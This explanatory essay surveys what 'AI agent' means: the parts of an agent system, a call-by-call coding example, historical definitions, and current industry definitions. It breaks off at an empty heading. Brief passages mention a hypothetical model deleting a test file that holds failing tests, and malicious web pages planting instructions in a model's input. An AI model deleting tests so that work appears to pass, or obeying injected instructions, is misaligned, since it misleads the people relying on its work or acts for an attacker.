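# What "AI agent" means: competing definitions and the case for naming the parts of agentic systems

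## What is inside a system that people call an AI agent?

An AI agent is a computer system that uses an AI model to carry out a task by taking actions as well as writing text. It may search the web, edit files, run commands or fill in forms. In current systems the model is usually a large language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are well-known agents that write and repair software.

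The term "AI agent" has no settled definition. People who build, sell and buy these systems use "agent" to mean the language model, the software around it, a finished product, a single run of that product, or a lasting job-like role that the product fills. These differ in who controls them, how long they last and how they fail.

### The parts

The model is the trained network, which takes in text, returns text and stops. The programmer Simon Willison explains in *How coding agents work* that models are stateless, meaning they retain nothing from one call to the next. A chat seems continuous only because another program keeps the transcript and resends all of it with each new message. The transcript usually opens with a system prompt, standing instructions that the user does not normally see.

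A tool is a function outside the model, such as a web search or a file edit. A tool call is the model's structured request to run a named tool with given inputs. The harness is the program that calls the model, carries out its tool calls, returns the results and determines when to stop. In Willison's example, the system prompt describes a weather function and how to request it. When a user asks about the weather in San Francisco, the model outputs the function's name with the city as its input. The harness finds that request, runs the function, adds "61°, Partly cloudy" to the transcript and calls the model again, which can now answer. Willison estimates that a simple harness takes a few dozen lines of code.

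Scaffolding consists of the instructions, tool descriptions and context-selection rules that shape the model's view of the task. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, uses the word this way in its glossary *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), but developers disagree about where scaffolding ends and the harness begins, and some treat the words as synonyms. Orchestration controls which model call, tool or helper runs next. A programmer can fix that order in code or let the model's outputs determine it.

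Short-term memory is the transcript, which must fit in the context window, the maximum amount of text that one model call can handle. Long-term memory is stored in files or databases outside the model, and the harness copies pieces of it into later transcripts. A run is one execution of a harness and model on one task, with its own context. A persistent role, such as "code reviewer", is a named position that lasts across runs through standing instructions, stored memory, permissions or an account.

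### One failing test, call by call

Anthropic's *Agent loop*, a manual page for developers building on the loop that drives Claude Code, gives a complete example. The user types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". That file holds part of a program. A second file, auth.test.ts, holds tests, short pieces of code that check whether the program behaves as it should.

Before the loop starts with the first model call, the harness combines the system prompt, the tool definitions, any earlier conversation and the user's message into the model's input. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, the OpenAI engineer Michael Bolin (2026) describes this stage in Codex. The Codex harness inserts text before the user's message about which folders commands may write to, when to ask the user for permission, and which directory and command shell are in use.

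| Model call | What the model outputs | What the harness does | What joins the transcript |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 1 | A request to run the tests | Runs the test command | A report of three failures |
| 2 | Requests to read auth.ts and auth.test.ts | Reads both files | The contents of both files |
| 3 | Requests to edit auth.ts and to run the tests again | Makes the edit, then runs the tests | The result of the edit and a report that all three tests pass |
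| 4 | A short text announcing the fix, with no tool call | Ends the loop and delivers the text | The closing message |

That makes four model calls and five tool calls. In call 3, the model requested the edit and the second test run in one response, before it had any result from the edit. The harness ran them in order because Claude Code runs tools that change something one at a time, while tools that only read can run at the same time. The model's input didn't include the passing test results until call 4.

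The number of turns in this session depends on how "turn" is defined. Anthropic calls each pass through the loop a turn and counts four here. Bolin uses "turn" for everything from the user's message to the final reply, so the same session would be one turn.

Between model calls, the harness checks each request against its permission rules, runs it or refuses it, and appends the outcome to the transcript. A refusal goes back to the model as text in place of the tool's result, and the model then typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. OpenAI's *Running agents*, a manual page for the company's programming library, gives an example in which a user asks to delete a production database. If a human reviewer rejects the model's tool call, the database is not deleted and the model receives a rejection message written by the developer.

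The transcript grows with each call, and by call 4 it holds the first test report, both files, the edit and the second report. When a long session approaches the limit of the context window, the harness replaces the older part of the transcript with a summary. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost in this step. An instruction such as "leave the test files alone" can disappear from the model's input while the user thinks it still applies. Anthropic advises putting lasting rules in a project file that the harness adds to every request.

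The loop ends when the model outputs a response without a tool call, whether or not the tests have passed. If the model had output an admission of failure in call 4, the harness would have stopped too, and Bolin notes that the closing message is sometimes a question for the user. Developers can also limit the number of passes or the spending. With a limit of two passes, this session would have stopped before the edit. With a limit of three, the file would have been repaired, but the session would have ended in an error with no closing message, because the final text also counts as a pass.

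The model retains nothing after a session ends. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the harness writes every message, tool use and result to a log on the user's machine, and it copies a file before editing it so the user can undo the change. The next session starts without the old conversation, but it loads the project's instruction file and up to the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of any notes that the model saved through its tools in earlier sessions. A user can also restore the full transcript from the old log. Other systems store the record elsewhere. OpenAI offers a service in which it runs the Codex harness and saves the sessions itself, and a library that leaves storage largely to the customer's application.

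A team that wants every fix checked can store a role as well. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* includes a "code-reviewer", a small text file that gives a name, a description of when to use the reviewer, a list of permitted tools (reading and searching files), the model to run it on and a paragraph of instructions. Adding one line gives the reviewer a memory folder that persists across conversations. Handing the repaired auth.ts to this reviewer would start a second run inside the first, with its own context and model calls. Only the reviewer's final summary would return to the first transcript.

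### What "the agent" could name

Suppose that in call 3 the model instead requests a command that deletes auth.test.ts, the file containing the failing tests. The harness runs the command, and someone on the team writes, "The agent deleted the file."

As a statement about the model, this is literally false, because a network that turns text into text cannot delete anything. Read charitably, it means that the model, given that transcript, output a request for deletion, which would be true even if the harness had refused to run the request. Someone who reads the sentence this way will look at the model's training, consider switching to another model, or feed the same transcript to the same model several more times to see how often the request recurs. People easily read it this way when the product's name contains the model's name. Anthropic notes in its manual that phrases such as "Claude decides"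 refer to the model doing the reasoning.

Many developers use "agent" to mean the software instead. Willison, in *What is agentic engineering?*, describes the agent as software that calls a language model and passes it tool definitions, and Bolin writes of "our agent (or 'harness')". On this reading, the sentence is literally true, because a program executed a deletion command that its permission rules allowed. The obvious fix is a stricter rule. The sentence could be true even if the model never requested a deletion. For example, Anthropic lets a helper work in a temporary copy of a project, and the harness automatically removes that copy if the helper changed nothing.

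A buyer is more likely to mean the whole product, with its model, harness, tools, safeguards and default settings. Hugging Face treats the model, the harness and the product as three different things, and points out that two products with the same model can feel completely different because their harnesses work differently. Behavior also varies with the settings of a single product. In Claude Code's manual mode, the user must approve a shell command before the harness runs it. In its automatic mode, a classifier, a program that sorts actions by risk, reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones without prompting the user. So "Claude Code deleted the file" may mean that the classifier failed to block the deletion or that the user approved it.

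The sentence may also be about this one run only. In that case the log can confirm or refute it, but it implies little about what the same model and harness will do tomorrow. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview*, which describes a service that hosts the harness for customers, uses "agent" for the stored configuration of model, system prompt, tools and other add-ons, which the customer creates once and reuses. It calls a running instance a "session", so in its terms a session deleted the file.

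Last, the team may mean "our code reviewer", the standing role. The example reviewer only has tools for reading and searching, so if the sentence is about the reviewer, either someone has widened its permissions or the team is blaming the wrong role. The reviewer's track record is also a poor guide to any particular model, because changing one line of the file switches the role to a different model under the same name. Whether it is still the same reviewer after that change is a real problem of identity.

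### Two questions

Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, argued that people who build these systems had more or less agreed that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". But he said that business people often use the word to mean a replacement for a member of staff. He also called OpenAI the biggest source of confusion he knew of. It was using the word for systems that work independently, for a ChatGPT feature that operates a web browser, and for a programming library. The word's meaning varies this much even though the underlying loop is simple enough to write in an afternoon.

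The other question is whether naming the parts would prevent the harm caused by using the word loosely. In the case of the deleted file, the harm is that the team wastes effort on the wrong fix. It switches models when the fault lay in a permission rule, or tightens the rule when the model would have found another route to the same result. Willison thinks people who use jargon should be able to rely on sharing a definition, and that without one they can waste time arguing about entirely different concepts. One commenter on the Hugging Face glossary would avoid the bare word "agent" and write "application", "definition" or "instance", depending on the case.

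Naming the parts helps a team work out where a failure happened. A team that can write "In this run the model requested a deletion, and the harness carried it out without asking anyone" knows where to look. But the team can write that sentence only if it kept a log, and the sentence does not settle whether the vendor, the developer who set the permissions or the user who started the run should answer for the loss.

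## What did "agent" mean before language models?

Long before computing, lawyers used "agent" to mean someone with authority to act on behalf of another person, the principal. A contract that the agent signs within that authority binds the principal. Economists use the same two terms to study what can go wrong. The agent has their own interests and often knows more about the work than the principal does, so the principal may need to monitor the agent or design their pay carefully to get the job done as intended.

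The psychologist Stanley Milgram took this sense to its extreme. In his experiments, ordinary people obeyed instructions to give a stranger what they believed were electric shocks. Milgram described an "agentic state", in which a person sees themselves as the instrument of someone else's wishes and no longer feels responsible for their own actions.

In everyday speech, "agentic" now usually describes a person who sets goals and pursues them without waiting for instructions. Philosophers likewise use "agency" for the capacity to act on one's own intentions.

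### Obedience and independence in one word

Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, traced the definitions of software agents then in circulation to two ordinary uses of the word: one who acts, and one who acts in place of another with permission. The second sense includes the first, because anyone who acts in another's place must be able to act. Delegation usually involves some discretion too, because a principal who had to dictate every step would gain little from having an agent.

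An agent can be both obedient and independent, because obedience concerns whose goals it serves and independence concerns how much it decides without asking. A good estate agent serves the client but decides alone whom to call and when. An IBM white paper quoted by Franklin and Graesser included both in its definition of an agent as software that works on behalf of a user or another program "with some degree of independence or autonomy".

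It is harder to say whether a completely obedient agent is autonomous. In the workshop proceedings version of their paper, Franklin and Graesser imagined an agent whose only drive is to do what George tells him. They counted him as autonomous, though on the fuzzy edge of the concept, because obeying George is his own agenda. Milgram's "agentic" person behaves in much the same way, but Milgram meant that such a person had given up self-direction.

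Shoham (1993), in *Agent-oriented programming*, reported that AI researchers had "all but lost" what he called the original sense of "agent", someone who acts on another's behalf. That sense survived in economics and among user-interface designers, who described software agents as carrying out the user's wishes. Most AI researchers meant something that runs continuously and autonomously in an environment containing other processes and agents. A buyer who hears "agent" in the legal sense may therefore expect loyalty to the user, which most of these researchers did not mean by the word.

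### Actors that pass messages

One ancestor of the software agent was the actor, which was proposed as a way of structuring programs. In *A Universal Modular ACTOR Formalism for Artificial Intelligence*, Hewitt, Bishop and Steiger (1973) wanted to build AI systems from this single kind of object, which they described as "an active agent which plays a role on cue according to a script".

Functions, databases and even numbers count as actors in their scheme, and all computation consists of sending messages to actors. Adding two numbers, for example, means sending them to an actor that does addition. "Agent" here is a metaphor that explains "actor", and it implies very little, since a number has no goals. Delegation happens only between pieces of software. Each actor should either do the work itself or pass the responsibility to an actor that will. Actors also have a kind of independence, because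 each works only for other actors that have the authority to use it.

In a 1996 survey, Nwana traced the software agent back to Hewitt's work on actors. Later researchers kept the idea of a self-contained program that holds its own data, runs alongside others and communicates by messages, but they gave the program more control over its own actions. In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of a 1999 textbook, Wooldridge compared agents with the objects of object-oriented programming. He repeated the slogan "Objects do it for free; agents do it for money," meaning that an object runs a public method whenever another object calls it, while an agent can refuse a request.

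That independence is mainly from other people's programs. Wooldridge had in mind systems whose agents come from different organizations and have no common goal. An agent that refuses a stranger's request may still do everything its owner asks, so both senses of the word can apply to it.

### Agents as functions

Other researchers defined agents by what goes in and what comes out. Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, called an agent anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. A robot has cameras and motors. A software agent receives and sends strings of bits. Roli, in *Intelligent agents*, a set of lecture slides based on the book, gives the idea in one line:

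f : P∗ → A

P is the set of percepts, the possible inputs at a single moment. P∗ is the set of all sequences of percepts, and A is the set of actions. The function f takes everything the agent has perceived so far and returns its next action.

Roli's slides list thermostats as agents, and Wooldridge works through the example. A thermostat has two percepts, "too cold" and "temperature OK", and two actions, "heater on" and "heater off". Its action depends only on the current percept, so the function simplifies to a map from percepts to actions, f : P → A, with f(too cold) = heater on and f(temperature OK) = heater off.

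Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, has the same structure. Researchers call the function from observations to actions the policy and write it π. When the agent can observe the full state s of its environment, π(a | s) is the probability that it takes action a in that state. When it observes only part of the state, the policy can depend on the history of observations, as f does. After each action, the agent receives a new observation and a reward, and the learning procedure adjusts π to increase the total reward. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, reports that Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the field's standard textbook, describe an agent as having goals concerning the state of its environment, some ability to sense that state, and actions that affect it. They also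 argue that an agent should be able to learn from its own experience, which a thermostat with a fixed rule cannot do.

Russell and Norvig accepted even simpler agents than a thermostat. They treated a clock as a degenerate agent that perceives nothing, and a calculator's square-root function as a very simple agent whose percepts are keystrokes. They could accept these cases because they meant the concept as "a tool for analyzing systems", not as a way to divide the world into agents and everything else. Franklin and Graesser objected that if receiving input counts as sensing and producing output counts as acting, every program is an agent. They were right, but the objection matters only if the word is meant to sort programs into kinds.

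Neither f nor π specifies whom the agent works for. Russell and Norvig defined success by a performance measure that outside observers impose, so the only principal left is whoever sets that measure. They also noted that the agent need not represent the goals internally.

Their chapter has a second formula, agent = architecture + program. The program chooses actions. The architecture, which can include software as well as hardware, delivers percepts to the program, runs it and passes its choices to the effectors. A harness does much the same for a language model, so by this formula the agent would be the model and harness together. Yet the function f on its own describes the model quite well, since a transcript goes in and the next request comes out. Someone could therefore cite the chapter for calling either the model alone or the model with its harness "the agent".

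### The weak and the strong notion

The survey that later writers quote most often on this question tried to report usage without legislating. Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*, distinguished two ways in which researchers used the word. Under the weak notion, an agent is a computer system with four properties:

- **Autonomy:** it operates without direct intervention by humans or others and has some control over its actions and internal state.
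- **Social ability:** it interacts with other agents, and possibly with humans, through some kind of agent-communication language.
- **Reactivity:** it perceives its environment and responds in good time to changes there.
- **Pro-activeness:** it takes the initiative in pursuit of goals and does not only respond to events.

They called this notion weak because it was relatively uncontroversial, though it still requires more than Russell and Norvig's definition. A thermostat reacts to the temperature, but it takes no initiative and has no language for communicating with other agents.

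Under the strong notion, an agent has these four properties, and its designers also describe or build it using concepts that people normally apply to humans, such as knowledge, belief, intention and obligation. Shoham, for example, defined an agent as any entity whose state people view as made up of beliefs, capabilities, choices and commitments. He concluded that "agenthood is in the mind of the programmer".

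One of his invented scenarios shows how these words can be used. A welding robot named Calvin has promised to weld ten car bodies for Alfred. Brenda asks it to commit to four more special-order cars, and Calvin says it can't because that would conflict with its commitment to Alfred. Alfred refuses to release it. At Brenda's request, the program that coordinates the factory then orders Calvin to weld two of her cars, followed by as many of Alfred's as time allows. The word "commitment" is useful here because it explains why Calvin refused Brenda and who could release it from its promise.

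Describing a machine in mental terms can also add nothing to our understanding of it. Shoham pointed out that one could coherently describe a light switch as a very cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes we want it to. This description doesn't help us, because we understand the mechanism and can describe it more simply. He therefore set three conditions for saying that a machine has a mental property such as belief. We must have a precise theory of the property, show that the relevant part of the machine obeys the theory, and show that the theory helps people analyze or design the machine. These conditions don't require the machine to have an inner life. "Strong" describes how people model the system, so a system can be an agent in Shoham's sense and still do very little.

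The survey describes the weak and strong notions of agenthood as two usages, with no scale between them. Bent reads a little too much into it by treating the two notions as the first discussion of agenthood as a spectrum and a forerunner of the graded frameworks that researchers have proposed since 2023.

What counted as an agent also changed within a few years. In his 1999 chapter, Wooldridge adapted a definition he had written with Jennings, requiring only that an agent be a computer system that can act autonomously in some environment to meet its design objectives. He moved reactivity, pro-activeness and social ability into the definition of a narrower category, the *intelligent* agent. Under the broader definition, a thermostat is an agent, and so is xbiff, a small program that watches a user's mailbox and changes an icon when mail arrives.

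### The payroll program

Franklin and Graesser, at the University of Memphis, were often asked how an agent differs from any other program. To answer, they collected ten definitions, along with the FAQ of a mailing list on software agents, which deliberately gave no authoritative definition. The definitions included those of Russell and Norvig, IBM, Wooldridge and Jennings, Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab, Michael Coen of MIT's AI Lab, and José Brustoloni. Franklin and Graesser used an ordinary payroll program as a recurring test case.

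| Definition | What it requires | Is the payroll program an agent? |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Russell and Norvig | Perceiving and acting | Yes, unless someone narrows "environment", "sensing" or "acting" |
| Maes | Sensing and acting autonomously in a complex, changing environment to achieve set goals | Unclear |
| IBM | Acting for a user or another program with some independence | Unclear, especially if the program starts itself on a certain day each month |
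| Wooldridge and Jennings | The four properties of the weak notion | Unclear if it has a graphical interface and a primitive communication language |
| Coen | Holding dialogs, negotiating and coordinating the transfer of information | Apparently not, like almost all standard programs |
| Brustoloni | Purposeful autonomous action in the real world | No, and neither is any other software |

In their own definition, an autonomous agent is part of an environment, which it senses and acts on over time in pursuit of its own agenda. Its actions affect what it senses later.

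The last requirement excludes the payroll program because its output does not normally affect its later input. The program also does not persist over time, since it runs once and then, in their words, "goes into a coma" until someone calls it again. They thought most ordinary programs would fail one or both of these requirements. A spell checker run on a finished document is typically not an agent, but one that corrects errors as the user types might be. Whether a system is an agent can also depend on its surroundings, so a robot with only visual sensors is not an agent in the dark.

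Applied to current systems, this definition makes a distinction that Russell and Norvig's does not. A single call to a language model resembles the payroll program because its output does not change its own input. When the model runs inside a harness, an edit it requests in one call changes the test report it receives in a later call. Only the model and harness running together meet the requirement that actions affect later sensing.

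The definition is also broad. Franklin and Graesser accepted that thermostats and bacteria qualify, and they listed computer viruses as a class of software agents. They conceded that the category was too large to be useful and proposed narrowing it with further properties, such as learning or mobility. A single program could also be both an agent and a multi-agent system. Sumpy, which maintained a computer's files, consisted of parts that moved through the file system, compressed files, backed them up and put the program to sleep when the machine was busy, and each part met the definition.

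The exclusions can depend on how a program runs rather than what job it does. A payroll program that ran all month and read back the balances it had written would do the same job as the ordinary version, but it would satisfy both conditions that the ordinary version fails. Franklin and Graesser expected such problems and wrote that their definition "must fail around the edges", because only mathematical concepts have sharp edges.

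### Why nobody settled it

Franklin and Graesser suspected that each definition, including their own, grew out of the examples its writer had in mind. Researchers working on mail filters, robots and negotiating programs were generalizing from different systems. Wooldridge added that learning from experience is essential in some applications and undesirable in others, so a definition that required it would fit only the first group.

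He saw a consensus only that autonomy was central, and even that term was defined in several ways. For Wooldridge and Jennings it meant working without direct intervention, with some control over one's actions and state. For Franklin and Graesser it meant pursuing one's own agenda. Russell and Norvig deliberately required more than freedom from immediate human control. They called a system autonomous to the extent that its own experience determines its behavior. Suppose a clockmaker knows when the owner will fly to Australia and builds in the time change. The clock adjusts itself with no human involved, but Russell and Norvig would not call it autonomous, because they credit the intelligence to the clockmaker.

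The label was also spreading quickly. In a 1995 seminar paper, Jennings noted that people applied "agent" to everything from Microsoft Excel 5's Tip Wizard, which offered users advice, to linked expert systems with thousands of lines of code. Wooldridge and Jennings cited a forecast by the consultancy Ovum that the agent industry would be worth about $3.5 billion worldwide by 2000. Sellers hoping for a share of that market had little reason to prefer a narrow definition.

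Hewitt remarked at a workshop that the question "what is an agent?" embarrassed researchers in agent-based computing just as "what is intelligence?" embarrassed those in mainstream AI. Wooldridge and Jennings, who reported the remark, thought it hardly mattered whether people agreed on "potentially trivial terminological details" if many of them were building interesting and useful applications. But they warned that without discussion "agent" might become a "noise" term, open to abuse and misuse, and might confuse the research community.

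In 1993, two years before that warning, Shoham wrote that "agent" was meaningless without reference to a particular notion of agenthood, so he first stated exactly what he meant by it. In a later chapter, he said that work under the label varied so much in content, style and quality that terms such as "software agent" had become meaningless in general. Wooldridge and Jennings's tolerance is reasonable as long as writers define the term as Shoham did, because two researchers who each publish a definition and a working system can compare the systems and ignore the shared label.

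Bent argues that researchers may be able to keep the different definitions apart in their own work, but that explaining the differences to anyone else becomes increasingly difficult. Industry also used the word in its own way. Tech Brew's 2025 article *What is an AI agent?* revisits Franklin and Graesser's question. In it, Don Schuerman, the technology chief of the software company Pegasystems, said his company had been using "agents" for at least two decades, usually for autonomous background processes. A long-standing customer of such a company could have been using "agents" for years before any of them contained a language model.

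## How do companies and developers define an AI agent today?

Companies that sell language models define "agent" separately for programmers, business buyers and the press, and a single company's definitions do not always agree. OpenAI is the clearest example because it has published so many definitions.

### OpenAI's definitions

In January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, a service that used a web browser on the customer's behalf, and called it its first agent. At the launch, chief executive Sam Altman defined agents as AI systems that "can do work for you independently" (quoted in Willison, *19 posts tagged “agent-definitions”*). OpenAI's *New tools for building agents*, published in March 2025, uses almost the same wording. Like IBM's definition in the 1990s, OpenAI's requires an agent to work independently and on someone's behalf.

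OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, written for product and engineering teams, also requires the model to control the work by managing the sequence of steps, choosing tools as the situation changes and recognizing when the job is finished. The guide therefore excludes simple chatbots, programs that call a model once, and sentiment classifiers, which label a text as positive or negative.

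OpenAI's documentation for programmers uses a looser definition. In March 2025 it described agents as language models "equipped with instructions and tools", without mentioning independence. The news site TechCrunch reported the mismatch that month, in an article summarized in Slashdot's *No One Knows What the Hell an AI Agent Is*. In OpenAI's *Agent definitions*, a manual page for its Agents SDK (a programming library for building agents), even tools are optional. One example, "Calendar extractor", takes the sentence "Dinner with Priya and Sam on Friday" and returns the event's name, date and participants. It has no tools and needs only one model call. It counts as an agent in the SDK, but the practical guide excludes such programs.

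In July 2025, OpenAI also made "agent" a product name with ChatGPT agent, which gave ChatGPT a virtual computer with two browsers and a command line (*Introducing ChatGPT agent*, 2025). It asked permission before making a purchase, and the user had to supervise it while it sent email. These limits were justified because a malicious web page could plant instructions in the model's input, but they made the product less independent than Altman's definition suggests. OpenAI now marks the announcement as outdated.

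### Control, jobs and learning

Anthropic reported in December 2024 that its customers used "agent" in two ways. Some meant fully autonomous systems that work for long periods, and others meant systems that follow a set procedure. Anthropic called all of these "agentic systems" and divided them into two kinds. In a workflow, a programmer's code fixes the order in which models and tools run. In an agent, the model directs its own process and tool use. This distinction is separate from how much people supervise the system, since a workflow can run all night unsupervised and an agent can check with a person at every step.

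The distinction helps developers choose a design. Willison summarizes five workflow patterns from the same Anthropic article. In one, one model call writes a document and a second translates it. In another, the first call sends easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to a stronger model. Anthropic advises developers to use the simplest design that works, because agents cost more and their errors can compound. Hugging Face's *Workflow vs. Agent*, a community post, credits the same distinction to the documentation of LangChain, a library for building applications on language models. It adds that many real systems combine workflows and agents.

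Anthropic has also used more than one wording. In May 2025, Anthropic's Hannah Moran told a workshop that "agents are models using tools in a loop", which makes the model the agent. The company's ebook for business readers, *Building Effective AI Agents*, compares an agent to a "smart digital assistant". According to the TechCrunch report, Microsoft distinguishes agents from AI assistants.

Other companies describe agents by the work they do. The customer-management software company Salesforce listed six categories of agent, and its chief executive, Marc Benioff, wanted it to become the leading provider of "digital labor". Google calls its programming product Jules an "asynchronous coding agent". Willison was still avoiding the word "agent" on its own when Google released Jules, but he accepted this phrase because it specifies the kind of agent. Ryan Salva, a product director at Google, told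 TechCrunch that the industry had overused "agent" until it was almost nonsensical.

Some definitions require additional abilities. The French company Mistral includes planning, although Willison thinks its description amounts in practice to a system prompt and tools running in a loop. Benthall and Clark (2025) report in *Validity Is What You Need* that the chip maker Nvidia expects agentic AI to perceive, reason, act and learn from feedback. A coding assistant whose model, instructions and notes stay the same from one session to the next would not meet the last requirement.

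*Agent Lightning* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Microsoft researchers, gives the widest definition, which covers any software system that makes one or more language-model calls while it runs. The researchers were building a method for training the models inside existing agents by reinforcement learning, and they say they were not trying to introduce a new definition. Their method needs a record of each model call's input, output and reward. Fixed workflows can supply that record as coding assistants can, so the researchers had no reason to exclude them.

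### Four definitions applied to five systems

The table below applies four of these definitions to the same systems. OpenAI's definition, from its tutorial *Building agents*, is that an agent is an AI system with instructions, guardrails and access to tools "to take action on the user's behalf". For Anthropic, the table uses its 2024 distinction between workflows and agents.

The chatbot with search can request a search, read the results and search again before it answers. In the fixed workflow, one model call classifies a customer's complaint, a second writes a reply, and the program emails it. In the team, a lead model divides a research question among helper models that have their own search tools.

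| System | OpenAI: acts for the user through tools | Anthropic: the model directs the process | Willison: runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal | Luo and colleagues: contains a model call |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Plain chatbot | No | No | No | Yes |
| Chatbot with search | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fixed workflow | Apparently yes | No | No | Yes |
| Coding assistant | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
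| Team of cooperating models | Yes, several agents | Several agents, or a workflow | Yes, several agents | Yes, and the whole system can count as one |

Only Luo and colleagues count a plain chatbot as an agent. OpenAI explicitly excludes systems that just answer questions. A chatbot doesn't meet Anthropic's or Willison's definition because its model has no tools to direct.

**Chatbot with search.** OpenAI's tutorial lists web search among the tools a developer can give an agent, which suggests that this system qualifies. But the chatbot only answers questions, and it is unclear from the tutorial whether looking something up counts as acting on the user's behalf. The writer Chip Huyen, whose guide to agents Willison summarizes, compares tools that only read to sensors and tools that change something to actuators. By that comparison, this chatbot has sensors but no actuators. Someone worried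 about deleted files has good reason to treat it differently from a coding assistant, even though both run the same loop. The answers under Anthropic's and Willison's definitions also depend on whether the program searches once for every question, whatever the model outputs. If it does, the system is a workflow, but users can't see whether this is the case.

The definitions disagree most sharply about fixed workflows such as the complaint program, and OpenAI's own documents conflict on this point. The tutorial counts a system as an agent if it is connected to other systems and takes action based on the user's input, and the complaint program meets both conditions. The practical guide excludes the program because the model doesn't control the sequence of steps, and Anthropic and Willison exclude it for the same reason. Yet the program may send a thousand emails with nobody watching, while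 a coding assistant in manual mode waits for approval before it runs a shell command. In this case, Anthropic's definition would help a developer predict the order of the steps, but it would poorly serve anyone who uses "agent" to warn that software may act unsupervised.

All four definitions count a **coding assistant** as an agent, so developers who mostly discuss coding tools may rarely notice that the definitions disagree. This agreement also hides a difference in meaning, since Moran uses "agent" for the model and Luo uses it for the software system that calls the model.

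**Team of cooperating models.** Definitions disagree mostly about how many agents such a team contains. Luo and colleagues' wording makes the whole software system an agent, although they also write of "multi-agents". Willison didn't require that a user set the goal, because he wanted to include helpers that receive their goals from another model. Anthropic's 2024 article listed one such arrangement as a workflow. In it, an orchestrator triggers several model calls, and the system combines their results. In June 2025, Anthropic called its Research feature, in which a lead agent plans the work and creates helpers, a multi-agent system. Research fits Anthropic's definition of an agent better than the earlier arrangement does, because each helper directs its own searches.

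The number of agents in a system can reflect little more than how a programmer arranged the code. An example in OpenAI's practical guide uses four agents to translate "hello" into three languages, a manager and one for each language, though a single model call could do the same job. Benthall and Clark compare such divisions to splitting a program into subroutines, and argue that they don't by themselves change who is responsible or the system's goal. In May 2026 Willison added to his collection a remark by Boris Mann, who called the phrase "11 AI agents" meaningless, about as informative as saying that someone has 11 spreadsheets or browser tabs.

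### Have developers agreed on "tools in a loop"?

Before settling on a definition, Willison asked people on Twitter for theirs and received 211. He used Gemini, Google's language model, to summarize them and sort them into 13 groups. That count is only a rough measure of their variety, since another model or a person might have grouped them differently.

He based his September 2025 claim of convergence partly on noticing that he used "agent" in conversation without defining it. He also pointed out that Anthropic had adopted the phrase "tools in a loop" and that the programming interfaces many companies offered for their models already followed the pattern. The definition requires a goal because the loop has to stop somewhere. It does not separately require memory because the transcript and extra tools can supply it.

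Technical documents from 2026, such as Bolin's account of Codex and Anthropic's manuals, support his description of the mechanism. OpenAI now sorts its developer services partly by who runs the loop.

Companies and developers agree less on the word "agent." *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) quotes OpenAI's and Anthropic's definitions as of 2026. OpenAI still emphasizes independence, and Anthropic still emphasizes control by the model. The paper also quotes a 2026 textbook by Mehta, which describes agents as "intelligent software entities" capable of perception, autonomous decisions and network optimization. A 2026 article by Jhi and Park describes them as autonomous systems that complete specific tasks and communicate with other agents. If communicating with other agents is a requirement, a coding assistant working alone is not an agent. OpenAI's library still lets a programmer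 create an agent with no tools.

Willison claimed agreement only among technical implementers, and his claim describes well what most of them are building. It is a less reliable guide to what an object named "Agent" contains in a given programming library. PydanticAI, a library Willison described in December 2024, defined its agent as a container for a system prompt, tools and an optional format for the result, and such a container does nothing until other code runs it.

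Even two expert programmers can mean different things by "agent". In October 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy said on a podcast that the "year of agents" would really take a decade. The day before, Willison had accepted 2025 as the year of agents. Karpathy was thinking of something like an employee or intern that remembers what people tell it and keeps learning, while Willison was thinking of coding tools that run in a loop, which already existed. So both could be right about the timing. But they disagreed about more than the word, because Karpathy had also found Claude Code and Codex unhelpful when he wrote nanochat, a project with unusual code. Defining "agent" would have separated his forecast about artificial employees from his complaint about existing tools, but would not have settled whether those tools were any good.

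### "Agentic AI" as a separate label

Lassiter and Bent warn that writers increasingly mix up "AI agents" and "agentic AI". The second label has at least three uses, including Anthropic's broad one, in which "agentic systems" cover everything from fixed workflows to systems whose models direct themselves. Ranjan Sapkota and colleagues proposed a narrower use in 2025. They reserve "AI agent" for a single system that uses tools on a narrow task, and "agentic AI" for several agents that divide a larger task, coordinate their work and keep a lasting memory. Under their definitions, a coding assistant working alone is an AI agent but not agentic AI, however long it runs, whereas Anthropic would call it agentic.

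Benthall and Clark define agentic AI by how businesses buy it. They compare four existing perspectives (classic computer science, law, recent research and industry) and propose a fifth, which they call realist. It treats agentic AI as a way of delivering software, comparable to software as a service, in which customers use a program that the vendor runs for them. The vendor's AI application carries out several connected steps in a company's processes, often to replace or assist employees. A robot that explored the deep sea and collected unknown creatures by itself would not qualify.

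Benthall and Clark's definition doesn't require a language model either. They argue that a company with good tests of whether an application does its job can often replace the language model with a simpler model that is easier to interpret. A hobbyist's coding loop is therefore an agent for Luo and colleagues but not agentic AI for Benthall and Clark. Under their definition, an insurer's multi-step claims service could be agentic AI even if it contains no language model.

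They focus on the application because a model's average accuracy is a poor guide to how it will perform on a long task. If a system gets each step right 90 percent of the time and errors at different steps are independent, a task that needs four correct steps will succeed about 66 percent of the time (0.9⁴). The buyer therefore has to test the whole application in the setting where it will run. That is good advice under any definition, and the realist definition is also a persuasive description of what vendors are selling. But a buyer can learn little from it about what a particular product can do without approval, because a tightly scripted service and one directed by a model could both satisfy it.

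### Marketing and relabelled products

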